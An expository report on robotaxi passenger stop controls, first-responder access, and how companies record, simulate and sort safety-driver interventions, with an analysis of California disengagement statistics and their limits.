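Zoox's robotaxi and the Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals. Other robotaxis still have them, and companies differ in how close to these controls they let passengers sit. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes a Waymo Jaguar with one passenger seat in the front. Baidu allows no passengers in the front of its fifth-generation car but allows one in the front of its sixth-generation car, which has a cover over the steering wheel.

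A software lockout makes the robotaxi ignore steering and pedal input until company staff unlock the controls. In a test car, the same input would end automated mode.

An electric car's accelerator is easy to lock because it only sends an electrical signal. The steering wheel and brake pedal usually have a mechanical or hydraulic connection as well. That backup helps a safety operator, but it also makes it harder to lock out a passenger in the front seat. The steering motor can resist, but a strong person may still turn the wheel. Covering the controls or keeping the front seat empty is more reliable than using software alone. The car should also slow down and call support if it detects someone pulling at the wheel.

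The argument for letting passengers intervene is that they may notice something the system has missed, such as smoke in the cabin or a police officer waving the car back. *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), a post on Koopman's blog, adds claustrophobia and a threatening fellow passenger as reasons to get out quickly. But in nearly all these cases the passenger only needs the car to stop and doesn't have to steer it.

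The argument against unlocked controls is that the passenger may be a child, or may be drunk, half asleep or malicious. Even a sober adult may notice a hazard too late to intervene.

Suppose a passenger would grab the wheel for a bad reason on one Waymo ride in 10,000. At 400,000 rides a week, that is 40 incidents. If a bad grab does about as much harm as a good one prevents, unlocked controls would have to produce more than 40 rescues a week to do more good than harm. Each rescue would require a competent driver in the front seat who was watching the road when the system missed something. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the true rate would have to be far lower for unlocked controls to be worthwhile.

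A more serious objection is that a locked car leaves the passenger with no last resort if the driving computer freezes. The solution is to connect the passenger's emergency button to the same simple, separate controller that protects a safety operator. The button then starts a pull-over if the main computer is working, and the controller brakes if that computer has failed.

### How a car pulls over on request

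A well-designed pull-over would go through these steps, some of which the companies describe in their documents.

1. The passenger presses the button. The screen confirms the request immediately, shows roughly how long it will take and offers a way to cancel.
2. The system checks how far the trip has gone. In a patent filing for Waymo, Dyer, Torres and colleagues divide the route into stages, based on the distance from the pickup or the destination, and make the way the car stops depend on the stage. Somebody who presses the button 50 metres after pickup may have forgotten a bag, while somebody near the end may just want to walk the rest.
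3. Using its map and sensors, the system finds places ahead where the car could stop legally. It rules out junctions, crossings, railway tracks and gaps too short for the car.
4. It chooses the nearest place where a passenger can get out without stepping into traffic or a cycle lane. If another car takes the space, it goes on to the next one.
5. The car parks, turns on its hazard lights and unlocks the doors on the kerb side.
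6. Staff call to check on the passenger, and record the reason for the stop. A passenger who felt sick has not found a fault in the driving.

A robotaxi travelling at 25 mph on a street takes 18 seconds to reach a space 200 metres ahead. At 65 mph on a highway, it takes more than 80 seconds to reach an exit a mile and a half ahead, which will feel very long to a passenger who wants to get out. The exit is still usually the better choice, because stopping on a narrow shoulder would leave the passenger beside fast traffic.

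If there is smoke in the cabin, 80 seconds is too long and the car should use the first usable shoulder. The car can't tell from a button press whether the situation is that urgent, so it should start moving to the outside lane at once while asking through the screen and speakers whether anyone is in immediate danger. If nobody replies, taking the exit is reasonable, since an ambulance can reach the car more easily there.

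In April 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed its exit and then tried to pull over on a highway, although the passenger hadn't asked it to stop. Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* quotes the rider's posts about the incident. The rider estimated that traffic was passing at 80 to 90 mph. The screen showed that the car was looking for a safe place to pull over. A support agent came on the line, but the connection broke seconds later. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns* adds that a person had to intervene, but it is a brief AI-generated summary and doesn't explain what the person did.

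A car that misses its exit shouldn't stop on the highway, because it can take the next one. The passenger needs an explanation that doesn't depend on a phone call, and the car should never tell anyone to get out before it has parked.

### Cars that drive in circles

A passenger may also need to stop a car that is driving safely but making no progress. *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* (Dnistran, 2025) describes a ride in Austin that began in a busy car park. Cones blocked the usual exit, and the temporary way out required driving against the painted arrows. The car kept circling, and the operator in the front passenger seat did not intervene.

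The passenger called support on the sixth loop. The car made one more loop before a second agent stopped it. About a minute later it began creeping forward at one or two miles an hour, which made the passenger suspect somebody was driving it remotely. The car resumed normal driving after five or six minutes.

The passenger shouldn't have had to report this. A car can easily record that it has passed the same spot three times without getting closer to its destination. It should then request remote assistance and offer to let the passenger out, which is usually easy in a car park.

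### Passengers who don't wake up

None of these controls helps a passenger who is asleep or unconscious. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo trip. A remote assistant tried several times to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

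Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or 11 a month. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

The calls waste a lot of crews' time, but 3% of 99 is still about three people, so companies can't simply stop making them, though they can sort them better. Staff could first try a loud alarm, the cabin lights and the passenger's phone. If the camera shows normal breathing, the company could send its own employee, and call 911 if the passenger still doesn't wake. If staff can't see any breathing, they should call 911 immediately. A sensor that detects chest movement would help in a dark cabin, where a camera may not show breathing.

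Companies have a financial reason to rely on fire crews, which cost them nothing, rather than keep their own employees on standby. That may change in California. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) explains that a new law, SB 1246, will require companies to send local technicians to incidents that need help on site. The law takes effect in July 2028.

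### What California requires for emergency crews

California's 30-second limit for answering emergency calls also applies to a voice device on the car, which lets a police officer or firefighter standing nearby talk to the company's remote staff.

The California DMV also requires remote staff who can immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" might let a company offer only one of the three. A company should offer all three, because a fire crew needs a robotaxi moved if it is blocking the station's driveway.

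An official can also send a company a geofencing message, an instruction to keep its cars out of an area. The company must pass this to its fleet within two minutes. A car at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles in that time, so one several streets away may reach the fire before the instruction arrives. Geofencing keeps later cars out, but those already nearby must recognise cones, flares and hand signals themselves. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

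The rules don't require a car to have an override system, but if it has one, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilise or move the car, and the company must train them. Every company must publish a plan that explains how to approach the car, check whether it is in automated mode, cut its power, free the passengers and clear it from the road. The company must review the plan at least once a year.

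### Stopping and moving the car at the scene

Under Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), crews ask support to immobilise a Model Y. They also box it in on all sides with objects its cameras can see and chock its wheels. Opening a door or unbuckling a passenger's seat belt also makes the car park and leave automated mode. Tesla recommends keeping the door open so that the car can't start again.

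To clear the road, the crew first asks Tesla to move the car remotely. If that fails, a uniformed officer can show a badge to a camera on the door pillar, and Tesla's staff then unlock the wheel and pedals. The last option is a tow truck.

Zoox gives crews less control. Its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) explains that only Zoox staff, remotely or at the scene, can turn off automated mode. Crews can use a button on the outside of the door to open it or talk to a remote operator. The car weighs 2,650 kilograms and has no steering wheel, and it has to be towed if it can't move under its own power.

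The Cybercab has the same difficulty. Teslarati reports that Tesla is adding a manual driving mode for fleet staff, typically limited to 2 mph. Once somebody has unlocked the mode, that is fast enough to clear a lane, since moving the car 30 metres takes about half a minute.

Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, told reporters that a firefighter can't look up a car's maker and procedure during a four-minute response, and asked for one standard approach. He is right, at least about the first minute at the scene. Every robotaxi could have the same voice button and the same light to show that it will not move, even if towing instructions differ by maker.

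Training only partly makes up for the differences. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo says it has trained more than 15,000 emergency workers. Tesla's *First Responder Information for Robotaxi* offers training on request, so a crew that hasn't asked may first encounter the car in an emergency. Under SB 1246, a state body will have to certify companies' training in manual overrides. Companies could also face penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks emergency work for more than 30 minutes.

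### Keeping the controls out of the wrong hands

Someone can use a control that stops a robotaxi to block traffic or reach its passenger. *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*, from the German operator MOIA, warns that the company may exclude people who misuse its emergency button. Exclusion is fair for repeated, deliberate misuse, but punishing honest mistakes will make people hesitate in a real emergency.

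Stopping may also be the wrong response when the threat is outside the car. Jalopnik describes passengers harassed by people around their robotaxis. Waymo suggests calling 911, contacting support or changing the destination, but a new destination doesn't help if someone is standing in front of the car. Support staff should be able to keep the doors locked, call the police and get the car moving as soon as the way is clear.

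Companies have to verify that people who claim to be officials really are. Tesla's camera check is reasonable, but when someone phones in a geofencing request, the company asks for details such as a name, agency and badge number, which an impostor could invent. Calling back through the emergency dispatcher would be safer. A Model Y that detects a police car behind it pulls over and lowers its front windows, but doesn't automatically unlock for a routine stop if someone is inside. In that case, it would be better to keep the windows almost closed until staff have confirmed who is outside.

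Controls that move the car should have the strictest checks. Immobilising it should be easy and work without a network, since a camera check is impossible in an outage like Wuhan's. This lets pranksters stop cars, but they can already do that by standing in the road.

### A short test for a passenger stop control

Testers should include people who have never ridden in the car and people with disabilities. The accessibility company Evinced describes a blind passenger in a Zoox who found Braille only on the emergency call button and triggered it by touching the Braille. Waymo's *Accessibility features* describes on-screen text for deaf riders, including a message when support needs to call. The time limits below are suggested starting points.

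- A first-time passenger can find the control within five seconds, from any seat and in the dark.
- A blind passenger can identify it by touch without setting it off, and a deaf passenger can follow the whole exchange with support in text.
- The car confirms the request within one second and begins looking for a place to stop before anyone answers the call.
- The passenger can cancel an accidental press.
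- On a highway, the car heads for an exit or a wide shoulder, shows how long that will take, and gives no instruction to get out until it has parked.
- The control still works when testers cut the network, and it still brakes the car when they freeze the main computer.
- When an actor pretends to be unconscious, a member of staff checks the cabin within a minute of the car stopping.

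## Recording and sorting interventions

Engineers may not look at an intervention until days after it happened. By then the scene has changed and the operator has forgotten the details, so the engineers depend on what the car recorded.

A robotaxi produces too much data to keep all of it. It can hold the latest minute or so in memory, overwriting it continually, and save it permanently when somebody intervenes. This keeps the data from before the intervention, which matters because the cause may come well before anyone touches the controls. California can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a takeover that followed a system failure. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used segments that also run for 30 seconds after the takeover.

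### What to save

A useful record contains:

- the camera, lidar and radar data, with the car's position and speed
- the objects the system detected, the paths it predicted for them, and its own plan, at every planning step
- the system's commands and the person's inputs, such as pedal positions, steering torque and button presses, all timed by the same clock
- the software version, the map version and any fault codes
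- messages to and from remote staff, with the images they had on their screens
- the operator's reason for stepping in

Operators should speak their reason for intervening into a microphone, because typing would take their eyes off the road, as Uber's tablet did. "I thought she was about to step out" is much more useful than "pedestrian" because it describes what the operator expected. The company should record the reason before showing the operator any simulation of the event, because the simulation could change how they remember it.

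The monthly reports that the California DMV requires on these takeovers contain much less. They give the time, the location to within about 11 metres, and a plain-language description of the causes. The rule doesn't require the software version, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether an update helped.

### The plan the car never carried out

The most valuable item in an intervention record is the system's plan at the moment the person intervened, because it is the only item that shows what the car was about to do.

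Two takeovers could look nearly identical on video, with a cyclist swerving around a pothole and the operator braking. In one record, the system had already planned to brake 0.3 seconds later. In the other, it planned to hold its speed. The first operator was slightly quicker than a system that was working properly, and the second prevented a crash. Without the recorded plans, an engineer would probably file the two events together.

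Engineers can try to recover a missing plan by rerunning the software on the saved sensor data. They need the same software and map, and even then small timing differences can change the result. Saving the plan takes little space compared with video, so it is better to save it than to rely on reconstruction.

The log should include the sequence of plans leading up to a takeover, because the system replaces its plan several times a second. The sequence can show, for example, that the system was switching between passing a van and waiting behind it, which may be why the operator lost patience. The planner should also keep running for a few seconds after the takeover, without controlling the car, to show whether it would have detected the danger.

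### Sorting the records

Most disengagements don't prevent a crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 99.9% of the disengagements in Waymo's cars would not have led to contact. Only 27 led to contact in simulation, which implies more than 27,000 disengagements in total. A company needs a way to find the few that would have led to contact without having an engineer study every record.

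1. **Set aside faulty records.** Remove those with missing sensor data or a broken track of the car's movement, but first check whether the gap is the failure itself. If a camera died and the operator took over, automatic filtering would throw away the evidence.
2. **Separate precautionary from necessary takeovers.** Compare the system's plan with what happened, and simulate the doubtful cases. Some takeovers have nothing to do with the driving, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, describe software that sets such cases aside automatically.
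3. **Rate the severity.** Estimate how badly somebody could have been hurt without the intervention, and how likely that was.
4. **Find the cause.** Start with the sensors and work towards the controls, looking for the first thing that went wrong.
5. **Group repeats.** Forty takeovers at one badly mapped junction are one problem with forty examples. Divide by the number of times cars drove through, or busy streets will always look worst.
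6. **Assign an owner.** Give each group to a named person, with a deadline that depends on severity, and close it only when a new version passes a test based on those events.

Records of precautionary takeovers are still worth keeping. They show where the car makes people nervous, and a sudden increase in these takeovers may be an early sign of a bad update.

| Cause | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
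| Perception | The object is visible in the sensor data but missing or wrong in the system's list |
| Prediction | The object is on the list, but the system expected it to move differently |
| Planning | The list and predictions are right, but the plan leaves too little room |
| Map | The plan fits the stored map, but the street has changed |
| Hardware | There are gaps or fault codes, or the car didn't follow a command |
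| Remote staff | The car followed a wrong or outdated answer |

Some events have several causes. In the Tempe crash, the software misidentified Elaine Herzberg, mispredicted her path, and then delayed braking, as it was designed to do. Causes are harder to identify with a pure end-to-end model, because it may produce no list of objects or predictions to check.

In an invented case, a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h when a man steps off the pavement 25 metres ahead to catch a bus across the road. The operator brakes at once, stops well short of him and says, "He was running for the bus."

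The record is complete, so it passes the first step. The system had planned to hold its speed. A simulation shows that it would have started braking 1.6 seconds after the operator did. By then it would have been about 7 metres from the man, and it would have hit him at about 17 km/h while braking at 7 m/s². The takeover was therefore necessary, and the severity rating has to allow for an injury.

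The system had detected the man nearly two seconds before the takeover but expected him to stay on the pavement, so the cause was a prediction error. A search finds 13 similar takeovers near stopped buses. Of the 14, 11 happened with the newest software and three with the previous version, over about the same mileage. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would happen about 3% of the time.

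The head of the prediction team becomes responsible for the problem. The company also warns its operators at the next briefing and lowers the cars' speed beside stopped buses until a new software version handles all 14 cases.

### How Waymo simulated its takeovers

The second and third steps depend on counterfactual simulation. Waymo's 2020 study is still a useful example because it explains the method and lists the results, though it covers the company's own cars and mostly its 2019 software.

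Schwall and colleagues studied 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with operators at the wheel, and 65,000 miles driven without an operator from January 2019 to September 2020. The cars were involved in 20 actual contacts, including a pedestrian walking into a stopped car.

To find out what the operators had prevented, Waymo gave its driving software the car's position and motion from just before each disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data. The software then drove a simulated car for a few seconds. Waymo used the version that had been in the car at the time, because engineers had already improved later versions using what they learned from these events. It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.

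An overlap in the simulation did not necessarily mean that a crash would have happened. In the study's example, a robotaxi begins to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the robotaxi does slow down, and the car behind, replayed as recorded, drives through it.

Waymo therefore added a second stage for overlaps. This stage replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would respond to the surprise, given a realistic response time and limits on braking and swerving. If the Waymo vehicle and the other road user still touched, Waymo counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

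This produced 27 simulated contacts. Two of the 20 actual contacts happened after an operator took over and would have been worse without the takeover, so Waymo counted their simulated versions instead. The final count was 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Minor injury possible, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
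| Total | 18 | 29 |

Counting only actual collisions would have been misleading, because it would have left out 62% of the contacts, including five of the eight most serious. In the worst contact, which was simulated, an oncoming driver turned left across the robotaxi's path. In four others, a driver tried to pass on the right while the robotaxi was slowing for a right turn. Grouping should reveal repeated patterns like this.

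The study found no contacts likely to cause severe injuries, but it notes that 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate how often those would happen. The driverless miles included just one collision, in which another car rear-ended the robotaxi, so they don't give a useful collision rate either.

### What would the other driver have done?

The method's weak point is its assumptions about how other people would behave. In one case, a driver was coming the wrong way down the robotaxi's lane late at night. In the simulation, the robotaxi stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because Waymo assumed that the driver was badly impaired or tired and would not react. That is plausible, but a last-moment swerve by the driver might have prevented the crash.

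A small change in response time can have the same effect. Say a simulated robotaxi brakes from 40 km/h with a car 15 metres behind it at the same speed, and both brake at 6 m/s². If the second driver responds in 1 second, the car stops about 4 metres short. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds, the car hits the robotaxi at about 16 km/h. Waymo's published results used models that gave a single response each time, so a case like this would count as either a crash or no crash. It would be better to run the case with many plausible response times and report how often the cars collide, which the study mentions as a possible improvement.

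The two-stage check also has a bias. It uses the model of human behaviour only after the first stage finds an overlap, so the model can remove a crash from the count but can't add one. Suppose a pedestrian stops because the operator brakes sharply and the tyres squeal. In the first simulation, the robotaxi doesn't brake but the pedestrian still stops, so the robotaxi passes safely. Without the squeal, the pedestrian might have kept walking. Engineers should therefore also simulate near misses in which the other person may have been reacting to the takeover.

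Waymo has since developed a more elaborate tool called ReD (Reference Driver), which models how a careful, competent person avoids a crash (Waymo, 2026). Its predecessor mainly estimated when a person would react, while ReD also models how they update their beliefs about other road users and choose between braking and swerving. Waymo judges its own system against ReD. It says the same approach could model other road users, but a model of a careful driver would not suit someone driving in the wrong lane.

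Waymo (2026) also presents a simulator, the Waymo World Model, that can simulate the car taking a different route from the one it drove. One use is to test whether a car that yielded could safely have driven more confidently. This question is nearly the reverse of the 2020 question, and it suits a fleet with few operators available to take over.

A more detailed simulation can still be wrong. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the developer Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7% on its own test, while Waymo relies on internal benchmarks, so the two companies' results can't be compared. For sorting takeovers, a better check is to simulate events where the system stayed in control and compare the predicted movements of everyone nearby with what they did.

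### Finding events without an intervention

A company that studies only interventions will miss mistakes that ended harmlessly. It needs other ways to find them, especially once its cars have no operators.

In shadow mode, a driving model receives live sensor data but has no control over the car. The car logs moments when the model would have acted differently from the human or software driving. Tesla began using shadow mode with new hardware in 2016. According to *Tesla's new Autopilot will run in 'shadow mode'* (2016), the company wanted statistics on the software's false positives and false negatives, such as braking for nothing or failing to brake for a real obstacle. Teslarati described this as a comparison of human and computer, and expected Tesla to need the data to convince regulators. A robotaxi company can also run its next software version in shadow mode while the current version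 drives.

A disagreement doesn't show which driver was right. Most disagreements are also trivial, so the company has to set thresholds for recording them. It might log only cases where the two paths differ by more than a metre within two seconds, or where one driver brakes hard and the other doesn't. Shadow mode also hides errors that build up, such as a gradual drift out of the lane, because the real driver keeps the car in the middle.

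Hard braking is easier to detect. California will require a report when a test car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph brakes at more than 5 m/s² for half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph). The company must state what kind of object made the system brake, and it can answer "no recognized object". Events with that answer deserve attention first, because braking hard is usually right when a child is in the way but can cause a rear-end crash when nothing is there.

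Requests to remote staff show where the system was unsure, although many need no action. Stranded cars are a clearer sign of trouble. California's new monthly reports will cover every driverless test car that stops in a traffic lane and needs someone to drive or retrieve it. They will include how long the car stood there, what remote staff tried, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres.

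Passengers and bystanders notice things that sensors don't measure. When a passenger stops the car, the company should ask whether the driving was the reason. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the state, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These events can all go through the same sorting procedure, although there may be no human action to compare with the car's plan.

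### What companies reveal about their own process

Waymo reported in a 2020 study that it analysed every disengagement and added each one to a library of test scenarios. Human takeovers have a much smaller role in its recent descriptions of the process. Software called the Critic looks for poor driving in the millions of miles that Waymo's cars cover each week, and Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities. Other software labels the selected data. Waymo then generates a better response to each event, trains the driving model on it, and tests the result in simulation before release.

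Automation makes sense at this scale, since no team could watch all that driving. But Waymo builds the Critic, the simulator and the driving model from the same underlying AI model. If that model doesn't recognise a hazard, the car may drive badly and the Critic may miss the mistake. Waymo warns that without a good critic, a driver is "grading its own homework". Neither post gives the Critic's error rate. People outside the development team should regularly review a random sample of drives that the Critic has approved, and compare the Critic's findings with complaints and crashes.

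The 2016 accounts of Tesla's shadow mode describe how it collected disagreements between the driver and the software, but they are too old to show how Tesla now sorts robotaxi interventions.

In a 2018 experiment, researchers at the British company Wayve trained a car to follow a lane by rewarding it for the distance it drove before the safety driver took control. This method uses every takeover as a training signal without any sorting, but bad driving earns a higher reward when the safety driver is slow to react or tolerates mistakes.

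As for Baidu, it had still not explained the Wuhan stoppage by September, so other companies can't learn from whatever its engineers recorded.

### What the record misses

The most worrying omission from intervention records is a danger that the operator doesn't notice. Investigators will find it if it ends in a crash, as in Tempe, but a drive in which a pedestrian jumps back in time may look uneventful.

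A company can estimate how many hazards it has missed by comparing two methods of finding them. Suppose that operators catch 80 hazards in a month and an automated search catches 60, including 48 of the same ones. The search found 60% of the operators' hazards, and if it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 100. The two methods together found 92, so about eight escaped both. This assumes that the two methods miss hazards independently. But some hazards, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes, may be hard for both the operator and the software to detect, so the number missed is probably higher.

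The record of a late intervention can be misleading because it shows when the operator took over, which may be two seconds after the need arose. A reviewer should mark both times. Otherwise, engineers may look for the fault in the wrong part of the recording, and the company won't notice that an operator is getting slower.

Early takeovers bias the record because they cluster at junctions operators distrust. Operators' habits also differ. If a cautious operator usually works the night shift, the software may appear worse at night. Rotating operators between routes and shifts makes differences between operators easier to detect.

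Once the operators leave, the company no longer gets recordings of people correcting the car's driving. A hard-braking report or a flag from the Critic can show that the car drove badly, but not how a person would have steered through the same situation. Remote assistants still provide some human judgement, mostly about where a stopped car should go next. Waymo also uses responses generated by its own models, which may repeat the models' mistakes. Keeping trained operators in a small part of the fleet, particularly in new districts and after major updates, would allow the company to keep collecting human corrections.

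## What published intervention records show

Companies rarely publish the sensor data for a takeover or the plan the car was about to carry out, so outsiders learn far less about an intervention than the company's engineers do. For more than a decade, the main public source was the yearly disengagement reports that companies testing on California's public roads had to file with the state. California replaced those reports in April 2026, so the ones covering December 2024 to November 2025 are the last.

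### The last figures under the old rule

The old rule, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*, required companies to report who started each disengagement, describe the circumstances in language a non-technical person could follow, and state how many miles each car drove in automated mode each month. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that companies logged more than nine million test miles in the final year. That was about twice the 4.5 million reported for the previous year in the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

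The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog (2026) took the figures below from the state's data. It chose these three companies because it was campaigning against Uber's plans to carry passengers in cars driven by Nuro's system.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

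The California DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". In the last column, Zoox's result is three times as good as Waymo's and 94 times as good as Nuro's. Consumer Watchdog used the column to rank the companies and called Nuro's technology unproven. The written causes help to show why the reports don't suit such comparisons.

### The causes companies wrote down

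The best recent count of causes is in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation that sorted all 14,778 disengagements companies reported for 2022 and 2023. The counts below are approximate because they come from the study's percentages. The examples come from various years between 2014 and 2023.

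| Failure mode | Reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3,540 | The system misjudged where another road user would go |
| Planning | 3,060 | The car failed to give way, or moved into a lane of stopped traffic without slowing |
| Computer hardware and software | 2,510 | A software module froze; a monitoring circuit reported an error |
| Perception | 2,480 | The car missed the vehicle ahead; sun glare; small debris in the road |
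| Control | 1,600 | The car strayed from its lane or its planned path |
| Location and map | 1,270 | The map didn't match the street; the car misjudged its own position |
| Causes outside the system | 190 | Another driver made an illegal manoeuvre |
| Unknown | 160 | No usable description |

These groups are close to the ones a company would use to sort its own records, but they rest on much less evidence. Companies used only 542 different descriptions for the 14,778 events, so most entries repeat a stock sentence, and one sentence may cover hundreds of situations. "Incorrect behavior prediction" could mean that a car misjudged a child near a ball, or that it misjudged a van that was slow to leave a parking space.

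The totals also depend heavily on who filed. Apple submitted 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Between those years, planning fell from 30% to 9% of the causes, while control rose from 6% to 17%. Self-driving software didn't change enough in a year to explain those shifts. Khan and colleagues point out that some companies had stopped testing, others had started, and the rest had changed their software, their routes and the way they described events. The table therefore doesn't establish that prediction is the hardest part of driving for a robotaxi.

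Earlier studies each found a different leading cause.

| Reports from | Disengagements sorted | Largest group | Share started by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 5,328 | Perception, 44% | About half at most |
| 2014–2018 | 5,731 | Planning, 35% | 75% |
| 2022–2023 | 14,778 | Prediction, 24% | 86% |

The first row comes from *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), for which Banerjee, Jha and colleagues wrote software that assigned each report to a cause by matching keywords. They traced 64% of disengagements to machine learning (44% to perception and 20% to planning and control). Faults in computers and other hardware or software accounted for about 34%. Banerjee and colleagues counted roadworks, emergency vehicles and bad weather as perception problems because the car had to interpret them from sensor data. The 2014–2018 study that Khan and colleagues summarise put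 those in a separate group, which alone would make its perception share smaller.

The reports were also of poor quality. The 2014–2018 study discarded about 147,000 of its 159,840 disengagements because the two companies that filed them had described every human takeover as "operator takeover". In Banerjee and colleagues' data, 98% of Tesla's reports gave no identifiable cause, and Volkswagen reported a reaction time of nearly four hours for one driver.

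Two findings have held up better than the ranking of causes: broken parts and crashed programs account for a minority of disengagements, and most of the rest happen when the system is running as built but isn't good enough for the situation. A study of more than 2,500 reports from 2021, also summarised by Khan and colleagues, put 14% in the first group and 69% in the second.

The records also show that people start most disengagements. The share was 77% in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, which covers 2019 to 2022, and 86% in the two years after 2021. Some of these takeovers were precautionary, since companies told their operators to step in whenever they had doubts. In others, the car had presumably made a mistake without detecting it. The reports don't include what the car was planning to do, so readers can't tell the two kinds apart.

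### Why miles per disengagement cannot rank companies

Waymo's history is a good reason to distrust the metric. Its cars averaged 13,182 miles per disengagement in 2019, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, and 29,945 in 2020. The 2025 figure was 19,234, about a third lower than in 2020. The drop is far more likely to reflect changes in what and where the company was testing than much worse driving, since Waymo built a driverless service with thousands of cars during those five years.

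Companies also decide for themselves which takeovers to report. Khan and colleagues note that each company had its own definition, and that Waymo left out takeovers that looked harmless in simulation. Schwall and colleagues explain that they use "disengagement" for any event that ends automated mode, including routine ones, while California's definition covers only certain safety-relevant events. Their Phoenix study implies at least one disengagement every 226 miles. In California in 2019, Waymo reported 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles. Waymo's rate per mile was therefore roughly 58 times as high under the broader definition, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by differences between the streets of Phoenix and California.

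Nuro's 646 miles could therefore mean that its system was much worse than Waymo's, that Nuro reported more of its takeovers, or both.

A company can also raise its average distance between takeovers by testing on quiet, familiar streets, and lower it by moving into a crowded city centre. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) criticises the metric for ignoring the difficulty of the driving, the software version and how serious the outcome would have been without the takeover. A takeover for a wrongly parked van counts the same as one that saves a pedestrian. Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi (2025), in *Automated vehicles’ safety*, found that the reports reflect people's perceptions, the surroundings and the company's characteristics as well as failures of the technology.

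The reports also leave out most of the driving by the most advanced companies. They exclude simulation, systems below Level 3, and driving on private roads, in other states or under a deployment permit. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, nearly all outside these reports. Its 3.35 million California test miles are fewer than its fleet now drives in a week. Those test miles may also be unusually hard, since a company with a working driverless service mainly needs test drivers for new districts and unproven software.

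The most serious objection to miles per disengagement is that a company can score better by intervening less. Suppose two companies run identical software for a million miles each, and the software makes 100 dangerous mistakes and 900 others that look worrying but would have ended harmlessly. The first company's operators take over at the first doubt, about 1,000 times, and one crash still happens. The second company's operators wait until a crash looks certain, so they take over only about 100 times, and four crashes happen. The second company scores about 10,000 miles per disengagement and the first about 1,000, even though the second had four times as many crashes.

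Before the Tempe crash, Uber told its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which would have improved its score in this way. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the metric gives companies a reason to improve the number instead of safety. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests looking at miles per disengagement and miles per collision together, which would expose the second company in this example, but only if there were enough collisions for a meaningful comparison.

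Even so, people keep using the metric, probably because it is one of the few available for several companies. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes California's data as among the most trustworthy public sources on the reliability of self-driving systems. By contrast, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that monitoring data can support a comparison only if the companies count the same outcome, over known mileage, in similar conditions and with similar recording rules. California's disengagement reports meet only the requirement for known mileage.

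The figures are more useful for following one company over time, provided other changes are taken into account. Nuro's average distance per disengagement fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and its disengagements rose from 103 to 244 although it drove less. The change is far too large to be chance. A regulator should have asked Nuro whether its software had got worse or it had moved to harder streets, changed its cars or told its operators to be more cautious. The answer matters more now that Nuro has begun testing in the Bay Area with no one in the driver's seat.

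### How much 20 events can show

Zoox's result is also uncertain because it rests on only 20 disengagements. If Zoox had driven the same cars over the same roads for another year, it might easily have recorded 15 or 26.

Analysts usually express this uncertainty by treating disengagements as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a steady average rate. They then calculate which long-run averages are consistent with a count of 20.

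1. If the true average were 12.2 disengagements over this mileage, Zoox would have a 2.5% chance of recording 20 or more.
2. If the true average were 30.9, it would have a 2.5% chance of recording 20 or fewer.
3. The averages between 12.2 and 30.9 form the 95% confidence interval.
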